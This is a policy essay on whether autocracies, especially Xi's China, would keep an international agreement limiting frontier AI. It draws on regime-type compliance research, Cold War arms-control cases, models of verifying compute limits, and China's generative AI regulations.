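Cooperation requires states to be willing to negotiate agreements as well as keep them. Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez argued in 2014 that autocracies differ in the qualities that make democracies good partners. They expected single-party regimes to cooperate more than personalist ones because single-party leaders answer to more people, find it harder to reverse policy and are easier for outsiders to read. Data on everyday dealings between states broadly supported this prediction.

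Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, expected the same pattern in trade talks and did not find it. They counted how often pairs of countries made joint statements or backed each other in 1,567 documents that governments submitted to the World Trade Organization between 2000 and 2012. Differences between types of autocracy were negligible. Democracies cooperated more only with countries they already traded with heavily, including autocracies. A country's potential gains mattered more than its type of government. That fits the claim that self-interest can anchor an AI agreement, though joint statements in trade talks are easy for governments to make.

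Tobias Risse ran the first global statistical study of democracy and support for arms control. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, he found that democracies back conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but back nuclear arms control only when democracies lead the effort. Democracy therefore predicts support for limits on rifles and landmines much better than support for limits on the weapons great powers care about most. Frontier AI probably resembles the nuclear case more, because a few powerful states hold it and consider it decisive. If so, a Chinese proposal to limit AI could meet resistance in Washington partly because China made it.

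Rivalry may reduce states' support for arms control less than one would expect. In *External threats and state support for arms control*, Risse (2024) measured this support by combining votes in the UN General Assembly with his own coding of 1,178 resolutions, and found no significant effect of disputes or rivalries. He suggests that two effects may cancel out, because under arms control a threatened state gives up weapons but so does its enemy. In a later article, Risse finds that rivalry with a major power does reduce support among weaker states, which fear that the stronger side will write the rules, but makes little difference when both rivals are major powers.

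All of this concerns votes, and a government can vote for a resolution it does not plan to follow, though votes can still show who objects. In late 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports that the United States and Russia both opposed it, so the vote did not split democracies from autocracies.

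Treaties also depend on the officials who carry them out. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, sets out a survey experiment with about 2,000 senior bureaucrats who work in ten policy areas across ten countries, some democratic and some authoritarian. Each official sees hypothetical treaties that vary independently in subject, the values they express, how they are enforced, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. This lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects an official's wish to comply.

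They have announced their hypotheses but no results. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially when a treaty promotes liberal values or social and political reform. They expect the gap to narrow when a treaty is technical, respects each state's autonomy and already has the compliance of most other autocracies. If they are right, Chinese officials would be most likely to favour complying with an AI agreement if it were a narrow set of engineering rules, such as limits on the size of training runs, with no language about rights or open societies. But inspections would still reduce the autonomy that makes such a treaty attractive.

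### Signing what one already meant to do

Compliance rates can mislead for any state, authoritarian or not. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without one. If 60 states that already have no interest in a weapon sign a ban on it, compliance will be perfect, but the ban will have changed nothing. Deep agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement, and compliance with shallow agreements is a poor guide to compliance with deep ones.

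The 2024 understanding between China and the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons may be a shallow agreement of this kind. Neither government had said that it wanted to let a machine make the decision. Twenty years of compliance by both would be welcome, but it would be little evidence of whether either would halt its best AI model.

The selection effect can also run the other way, so that the worst offenders sign. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff start from the finding that authoritarian governments that torture more are more likely to join the convention. They argue that a government that signs and then openly goes on torturing shows its domestic opposition that it will do whatever it takes to stay in power and that international law will not stop it. A later article by Hollyer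 and Rosendorff finds that, across human rights treaties, past violators join more often and joining changes their conduct little at best.

Rulers would probably not sign an AI treaty for that reason, because breaking it would not frighten anyone at home. They might still sign one insincerely to slow a foreign competitor or get access to chips. The bosses in Chyzh's study, who sign more and comply less, look more like the torture convention's members than like the cautious states Downs describes.

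A shallow agreement could still be useful for the argument about rulers' self-interest. If a ruler already wants to hold back provided his rival does too, as in the middle column of the earlier worked example, a treaty has to convince the rival of this but doesn't have to change what the ruler wants. His signature is evidence of what he wants only if an insincere ruler would be less likely to sign.

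Suppose foreign governments think a ruler is as likely to cheat on a pause as to keep it. If he would sign in either case, they learn nothing from his signature. But suppose the treaty requires inspections that a sincere ruler would accept 90 percent of the time and a cheat only 30 percent. Once he signs, the chance that he is sincere rises from 50 to 75 percent (0.45 divided by 0.60). In the worked example, a state that put the risk from its own AI at 5 percent needed 51 percent confidence in its rival before it would pause, so 75 percent would be enough. A state that put the risk at 4 percent needed 76 percent, so it would still race.

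### Where Xi's China belongs

If Chyzh is right, it matters a great deal whether China is a machine or a boss regime. Between Mao Zedong's death and Xi Jinping's rise to power in 2012, most scholars would have called it a machine. Leaders shared power, and from 1982 the constitution limited the president to two terms.

Susan Shirk, a specialist on Chinese politics, argued in 2018 that Xi had brought back personalistic rule. The legislature had just abolished the presidential term limit, 36 years after it was adopted, which shows that even long-lasting constraints like those in Tokhi's study can end. In 2022 Xi began a third term as Party leader with allies filling the top committee. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. These events suggest that Xi controls both appointments and force, as a personalist leader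 does.

Alice Miller, who has studied the Chinese leadership for decades, argued instead in 2014 that Xi's prominence reflected a decision by the collective leadership, which wanted a stronger leader to push through reforms it had agreed on. Much has happened since then that supports Shirk's view. But *Credible Autocracies* (Perry, 2021) draws on work by Geddes, Wright and Frantz showing that dictators who inherit a ruling party are much less likely to concentrate power in their own hands than those who build one. Xi inherited a party that had governed for 63 years, so either he is an exception or its elite retains more power than outsiders can see.

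Nationalist protesters might also constrain Xi in some disputes, but they probably wouldn't hold him to a limit on AI training. Perry summarises research by Jessica Chen Weiss on how China's leaders allow or suppress nationalist protests against a rival. A leader who allows protests makes it harder for himself to back down, and so shows foreigners that he is serious. This works for disputes over islands, but a nationalist crowd would be more likely to object that Xi had accepted an AI limit from the Americans than to demand that he keep it.

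If China is still a machine, Chyzh's results imply that it is about as likely as a democracy to keep the agreements it signs. Perry gives a reason to expect this. Parties that share power make and change policy slowly, so an agreement should survive into the next leader's term. But his statistics are less encouraging for Washington, because democracies do not seem to get whatever assurance strong parties give each other. Pairs of regimes with strong parties were 44 percent less likely than mixed pairs to get into a military dispute, while a democracy paired with a strong-party regime was 61 percent more likely.

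If Xi is a boss, other states should expect him to sign readily and should learn little from his signature. They would need inspections, or limits that each side keeps only as long as the other does. How long he expects to rule would also matter more. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, which covers treaties signed between 1971 and 2009, finds that autocrats who expect to rule for a long time accept treaties protecting foreign investors, while those who feel insecure avoid them because they may need to seize the investors' money. Xi could therefore be a willing partner while he is confident of staying in power, but a poor one during an economic crisis or a succession fight.

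The disagreement among scholars weakens the optimistic answer, because Weeks's theory requires that foreigners can see that a leader's colleagues might remove him. If specialists in Chinese politics can't agree whether anyone could remove Xi, an American president has little basis for relying on that possibility. A government negotiating with China should therefore plan as if Xi were a boss, whether or not he is.

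None of this refutes Tegmark's argument from self-interest, since a leader who rules alone can want to protect himself as much as a ruling committee can. The type of regime matters once that motive weakens and the state's promise is its only remaining reason to comply.

### From many treaties to one

These studies average over hundreds of disputes or agreements, but an agreement to restrain frontier AI would depend mainly on two states. A state's regime type changes the odds of how it will behave but doesn't determine what it will do. In Weeks's data, even personalist regimes, which did worst, met no military response to slightly more than half of their threats.

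Averages from past data can also stop holding. Political scientists long treated the tendency of democracies to join more international organisations than autocracies as nearly a law. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) confirms the pattern for 1816 to 2023 as a whole, but not for every period within it. The pattern held in the 1940s and 1950s and again from the 1970s to the 1990s, but generally not before 1945, in the 1960s or after 2000. The theories behind it rest on permanent features of democracy, such as elections, so they gave no reason to expect it to stop. Weeks's main data end in 1999, and nobody has shown that her result holds for China in 2026.

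Compliance data also miss cheating that nobody detects. A tariff is public, and importers complain about it within days. But a company can train an AI model inside an ordinary data centre, and a breach that nobody discovers counts as compliance. The data also do not weigh breaches by their consequences. A trade agreement that both sides keep nine years out of ten is a success, because the tenth year only costs some exporters money. An AI agreement would have the same compliance rate if it held for nine years and a government secretly trained an uncontrollable system in the tenth.

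## What arms-control history shows

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, was in breach from the day it took effect, and hid most of its programme for another fourteen years. Yet in 1988 the same state began letting American inspectors watch it destroy nuclear missiles. Studying individual cases like these can show why it broke one agreement and accepted inspection under another.

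*Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons largely work, but that the rare violations can do serious damage. One reason it gives for governments' compliance is predictability, which here means knowing what rival states are doing.

### A ban without inspectors

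The Biological Weapons Convention offered the Soviet leadership a lot and required very little of it. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so a secret Soviet programme would have no American equivalent. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, an earlier British draft of the treaty included on-site verification and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The treaty came into force in March 1975.

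Much of the Soviet biological weapons work went on at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so satellite photographs couldn't show what an institute was really doing.

In 1979 the programme killed Soviet citizens. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts how staff at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. Soviet reports admitted 96 cases and 66 deaths, but nobody knows the true number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Party chief during the outbreak, conceded that the military was responsible. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk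 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) also attributes the outbreak to an accidental release from a Soviet production facility.

Soviet leaders did not stop their biological weapons programme after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. This fits the earlier prediction that a ruler restrains a dangerous technology only as far as his own safety requires, since a leak in a provincial city never threatened the Politburo. An AI accident that killed a few dozen people might have just as little effect.

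Foreigners learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and others followed. Zilinskas, who studied the programme for decades, notes that these accounts covered only the ostensibly civilian part. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy. The United States had accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of breaching the Biological Weapons Convention but could not prove it. Complaints under the treaty go to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, as China does now.

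The Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who found that in the late 1960s the US government spread false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. These hints may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Inspections could have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

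Chyzh finds statistically that party-based regimes, such as Brezhnev's Soviet Union, keep their agreements about as well as democracies do. But the Soviet elite that was supposed to hold Brezhnev to his promises approved the cheating.

### A radar too big to hide

Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's missiles. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither had reason to strike first. The two governments also had other motives. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. Soviet commanders later said the treaty had let them concentrate their money on offensive missiles.

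Both sides relied on satellites to check compliance. Interceptors are easy to hide, but the large radars that guide them take years to build. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet land. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) trace what followed in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. Soviet negotiators said the radar was for tracking satellites, though its design and position were clearly unsuitable for that. Mikhail Gorbachev's government then offered to stop building if the Americans stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. The Americans insisted on demolition. Gorbachev agreed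 without conditions in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a "clear violation". He said it had taken the leadership four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues don't believe him, because the Politburo had reportedly approved the site and Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum on the issue in 1987.

Former Soviet officials say the Soviet Union built the radar at an illegal site to save money. A legal site further north stood on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. The officials expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and dismiss the violation as a technicality. Some American officials suspected that the Soviets were preparing a nationwide defence, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

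So even near-certain detection did not deter the breach, because Soviet leaders expected a mild response. They were partly right, since President Reagan's administration said in March 1987 that compliance with past agreements was essential for any new ones, then signed a new one nine months later. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on cheating in order to protect the negotiating process. Krasnoyarsk only partly fits this pattern, because two administrations insisted on demolition and got it. But that took six years, and the Soviet Union gave way only under a new leader who wanted better relations with the West. An unfinished radar does little harm in six years, while an AI developer could train several generations of models in that time.

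### Counting missiles

In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, and the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, with inspectors from the other side watching.

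Agreeing on inspections was the hard part. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet officials in their most sensitive factories. In the second round of talks, they proposed monitoring a single production plant, where a sensor at the exit would detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

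A change of leadership may have made this possible. CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which summarizes a new book by Jane Vaynman, reports her argument that domestic political uncertainty can make arms control possible. States that already expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings may hedge with a lightly monitored one. On this view, a change of leader in Beijing could create an opportunity for an AI agreement as well as endanger an existing one.

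The INF ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The United States said Russia had fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for certain tests, and over a short distance from a mobile one. It said these tests together had allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile of illegal range. Russia denied this, put the range at 480 kilometres and showed the missile to foreign officers in 2019. NATO governments accepted the American account, but the intelligence behind it is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Koch and colleagues conclude that negotiators should not have let the inspections lapse. An AI agreement whose inspections ended while its limits continued would have the same weakness.

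### Keeping the limits without the checks

New START, in force from February 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and received regular data on the other's forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that this gave both countries insight into each other's posture. Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation and said it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same.

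Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits anyway, and it seems to have mostly done so. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though it judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Putin's regime is personalist, the type whose threats foreigners believed least in Weeks's study, but he still kept the limits that suited him. When the treaty expired, Moscow credited it with providing long-term predictability, BusinessDay reported.

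Putin could keep to the limits at little risk because neither side would gain much by breaking them. Both had spare warheads in storage, and the United States could have loaded hundreds onto bombers within days or weeks, so any Russian advantage would have been brief. His restraint therefore depended on how fast the United States could respond as well as on what he wanted.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an agreed extension, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. Sasipornkarn (2026) reported that Trump wanted a new treaty instead. RFE/RL (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with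 only one nuclear power no longer suited a world with several.

### What the Americans did

The United States has left three of these agreements. In December 2001 it gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty so it could build missile defences, and the treaty ended six months later. It left the INF Treaty in August 2019 over Russia's 9M729 missile. In November 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, complaining that Russia was restricting flights. Russia left that treaty a year later. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF and Open Skies treaties among the abandoned agreements that had made the security environment more predictable.

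All three treaties permitted withdrawal, and the United States gave six months' notice each time. Withdrawing with notice is very different from running a secret weapons programme, because the other side has time to respond. But a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that an American promise lasts only until a president changes his mind. The United States has also missed obligations. It finished destroying its chemical weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the final extended deadline. Russia also finished late, but six years before the United States.

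Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat than democracies. Their evidence can't establish this, because all four of their cases involve violations, and the violator in one was Germany, a democracy for most of the period. To compare rates, they would also have needed to count the agreements each kind of government kept.

### What China has accepted

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The treaty recognises it as a nuclear power, so it kept its weapons, and its main new duty was to avoid helping other countries get them. Membership helped the government regain some standing after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 had isolated it. Foreigners had few ways to check China's exports other than intelligence. In 1996 it emerged that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium. That May, under American pressure, Beijing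 promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors.

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. It had a commercial reason to join, since members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members. China declared former weapons plants and has since admitted inspectors to its chemical industry hundreds of times. The United States says it cannot certify that China complies fully, mainly because of Chinese research on drugs that could serve as weapons, but it has not published proof of a breach. The convention is the best Chinese precedent for AI inspections because its inspectors visit working commercial plants that have trade secrets to protect.

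China also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after what it said was its last test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so the ban isn't in force. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors would probably detect a large explosion but might miss a very small one. In 2020 the State Department questioned whether activity at China's test site was consistent with a complete ban.

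In the 1990s the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether China had learned new interests or merely adapted to pressure. A government has learned if it comes to see arms control as good for its own security, and has adapted if its goals are unchanged but it now finds cooperating less harmful to its interests than refusing. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of China's early record, though a growing community of Chinese arms-control specialists might later lead the government to learn. In *Social States* (2008) he gave more weight to status, arguing that China signed the nuclear test ban largely to avoid blame for blocking it, even though the ban made it harder for China to improve its warheads.

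If China had learned, it should have kept cooperating when the pressure eased and cooperation meant giving up more. Its nuclear build-up suggests that it did not. The Pentagon put China's arsenal at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. No treaty limits that number, so China has broken no promise. But it suspended talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. In February 2026 its foreign ministry said it would not join disarmament negotiations "for the time-being", because its forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level. It was still willing to discuss the subject with Moscow, and the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Russian and Chinese officials held consultations in Beijing two days before New START expired.

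China could make the same objection to AI limits for as long as it has less computing power than the United States. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could also interrupt AI talks that both sides wanted. Russia, too, refuses to separate arms control from other disputes. Still, an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have reached agreements even when relations were tense, so such disputes need not prevent agreement.

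If Johnston's early answer still holds, Chinese restraint on AI will depend on what China would have to give up and who is watching. But China's record on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties provides no test of the argument from self-interest, because none of those treaties dealt with a weapon that might act against its owner.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't agree to limit arms more often, since arms races are expensive and both sides should usually prefer to save the money. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because inspectors who can see whether a state is building forbidden weapons may also see where its defences are weak.

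In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. An agreement holds only if the chance of being caught outweighs the temptation to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the agreement and could lose if it collapsed. G is what the cheat gains from success compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

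Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 60. The monitor must then have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the effort. If the weapon is more decisive and G is 100, the required chance rises to 89 percent. Suppose also that any inspections giving more than a 60 percent chance of detection would reveal so much that the monitoring state would be tempted to exploit it. Then only the first agreement is possible. The problem disappears where satellites or spies are good enough by themselves, because no state has to admit inspectors.

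A ruler who fears losing control of AI expects to gain less from a secret AI programme, because he thinks it might destroy him. His fear therefore lowers G. If G falls from 100 to 60, an agreement that was impossible becomes possible. But Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know everything except whether the first is secretly arming. A real American president doesn't know how much a Chinese leader fears AI, and would probably demand enough inspection to stop a leader who doesn't fear it at all.

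Iraq shows how inspections can fail when a regime believes they threaten its survival. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. The palaces where he slept were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the weapons also guarded his life, so searching for weapons also meant examining his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials worrying that the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. Washington took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

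A ruler's wish to survive can lead him both to restrain AI and to refuse to let foreigners confirm that he has, which is a serious problem for any AI agreement built on that wish. If the computers that train China's best models also serve its police or army, inspecting them could expose what its leaders most want to hide. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse in closed states, where more is secret. Democracies have it too. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had.

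### Telling one use from another

Arms control depends as much on the kind of technology as on the kind of state. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some in more than one period. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, that access will show them things they were not meant to see.

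| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: satellites were enough | Warships: states relied on spies or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

In the last group they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly between 1978 and 1989, because a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and they had no good way to prove that the Shuttle wasn't a weapon without revealing their other secrets in orbit.

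Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the same group, because the difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code and the same methods will be used throughout the economy. They suggest that states regulate the use of such technology instead of its possession. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the harm. A delayed response might be tolerable for a cyber attack, but it would be useless against an AI that had permanently escaped control.

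The study's forecast may be too pessimistic about limits on AI training. Its 24 cases leave out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors, so it did not test anything much like AI. A limit on the largest training runs also wouldn't require anyone to separate military from civilian AI, because it would apply to both. Inspectors would need to know how much computing a site had done and what kind of task it was for. That is closer to accounting for nuclear fuel, which passes through a limited number of large plants.

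### Checking limits on computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how such accounting might work for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work matches the developer's description and follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

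Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what they do. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept data and compare it with the declared work. Sensors could measure a building's power use, while a small set of computers trusted by both sides could re-run samples of the work to see whether the results match. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage.

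A site with 10,000 chips would have 900,000 chip-days available over 90 days. If its owner declared work worth 600,000 chip-days, but the sensors' power records showed that nearly all the chips were busy throughout, about 300,000 chip-days would be unaccounted for. Inspectors could find this gap without reading any code. Like the sensor at the missile plant, the equipment would let them check a narrow question without exposing other secrets.

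Most of the technology needed to verify an AI agreement does not yet exist in a form that a government could rely on. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until engineers make substantial progress. Features inside chips are especially hard to trust if the country under inspection makes the chips. A limit on computing can also fail even if every state complies, because the amount of computing an AI system uses may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

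Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are available now, but the Soviet record is discouraging. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of staff, though most may have known only a fragment of the programme, and the first important defector came fourteen years after the treaty took effect. People in a police state don't decide independently whether to talk, because they all fear the same punishment. If 1,000 people knew about a secret programme and each had an independent half-percent chance of telling foreigners in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99 percent. Finding hidden buildings isn't certain either. American analysts think work on the Krasnoyarsk radar began a year or two before they noticed it, even though part of it was to stand 80 metres high.

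Detection also has to come early enough for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an AI pause in which the weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, it would need only 5.7 months if it resumed after 24 months. As the time left to respond shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the value of the pause to them. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months.

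Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is much longer than any of these. The figures depend on assumed payoffs and on computing power that doubles every six months, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. Including that exposure would shorten the pause. A cap on new chips, which Gan's example doesn't include, should lengthen it by slowing a breakout.

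### What separates kept from broken promises

Gorbachev's record is the most useful comparison because his government kept one arms-control treaty while breaking another. In the late 1980s, it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under inspection, as the INF Treaty required, but continued a secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West throughout, but that was enough to make his government comply only with the treaty that the Americans could verify.

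Governments accept inspections mainly when they already intend to comply, so inspections alone don't explain compliance. The radar shows that a state may cheat openly if it expects a weak response, and New START shows that limits can outlast their inspections if each side can quickly match the other. China's commitments are the hardest to interpret, because the ones it has most clearly kept required it to give up little that it wanted.

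| Commitment | How others could check | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: biological weapons ban | No inspections | Secret breach from 1975 into the early 1990s | Little risk of exposure |
| Soviet Union: ABM Treaty limits on radars | Satellites | Breach found in 1983, admitted in 1989 | Leaders expected a mild response |
| Soviet Union and Russia: INF Treaty to 2001 | On-site inspectors | Missiles destroyed | Gorbachev wanted the deal; inspections protected other secrets |
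| Russia: INF Treaty after 2001 | Intelligence only | Breach, according to the US and NATO; Russia denies it | Inspections had ended |
| Russia: New START | Inspections to 2020, data to 2023 | Limits mostly kept; checks stopped; expired in 2026 | Either side could respond quickly; quarrel over Ukraine |
| China: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mainly intelligence on exports | Sale to Pakistan, then a stricter promise | Few demands; American pressure |
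| China: Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections of industry | No public proof of a breach; US doubts | Trade and standing |
| China: test ban, signed but not ratified | Seismic and other sensors | No announced test since 1996; US questions | Status; the other major powers had also stopped |
| United States: ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties | Satellites, inspections, overflights | Open withdrawal with six months' notice | New priorities; complaints about Russia |

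## Laws that let the state halt an AI system

China's domestic law is a better test of the argument from self-interest than its arms-control record. A ruler who fears losing control of AI can give his officials the power to halt an AI system without any foreign government's agreement. If he acts on that fear, the power should cover models still in development, because a system able to escape its operators might do so before release.

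In practice, Chinese law reaches released models far more firmly than unreleased ones.

### Control over release

China regulates AI mostly through narrow rules, each covering one technology. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. The earliest rule, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or articles a user sees. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file its details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and assess its security. A rule on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and uses the same filing system.

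Political influence triggers the filing requirement. The operator of a video app with 100 million users has to file because the app could spread a rumour or gather a crowd. A model's ability to break into power stations would not trigger the requirement.

The generative AI measures of August 2023 extended this system to chatbots and similar services. The suspension clause is in Article 21 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Officials first apply the penalties in older laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials warn the provider or order it to correct the fault. They order it to "suspend the provision of the related services" if "corrections are refused or the circumstances are serious".

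This power to halt is binding, but an official can use it only after a provider has broken the measures, which mainly cover content, training data, privacy and labelling. A company that discovered its chatbot could copy itself to other computers might not have broken any of them. A determined regulator could probably still justify a halt under the general duty to provide a safe and stable service.

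The larger gap is in Article 2, which exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services" to the mainland public. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal applications. If a company trained a model for six months, spent another six using it to design a successor, and then launched a chatbot, the measures would bind it only from the launch. Inspectors could then demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms, but the riskiest work might already be a year old. A model offered only to foreigners would stay outside the measures.

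Newer rules follow the same pattern. Providers of AI companions, which imitate a human personality, must assess safety before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Those thresholds measure how many users a system has, but a model with no users can still be dangerous.

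### Authority inside the laboratory

The amended Cybersecurity Law comes closer to covering training. The amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, and Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes that it was the first since the law was adopted in 2016. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, but it gives officials no new power to stop anything.

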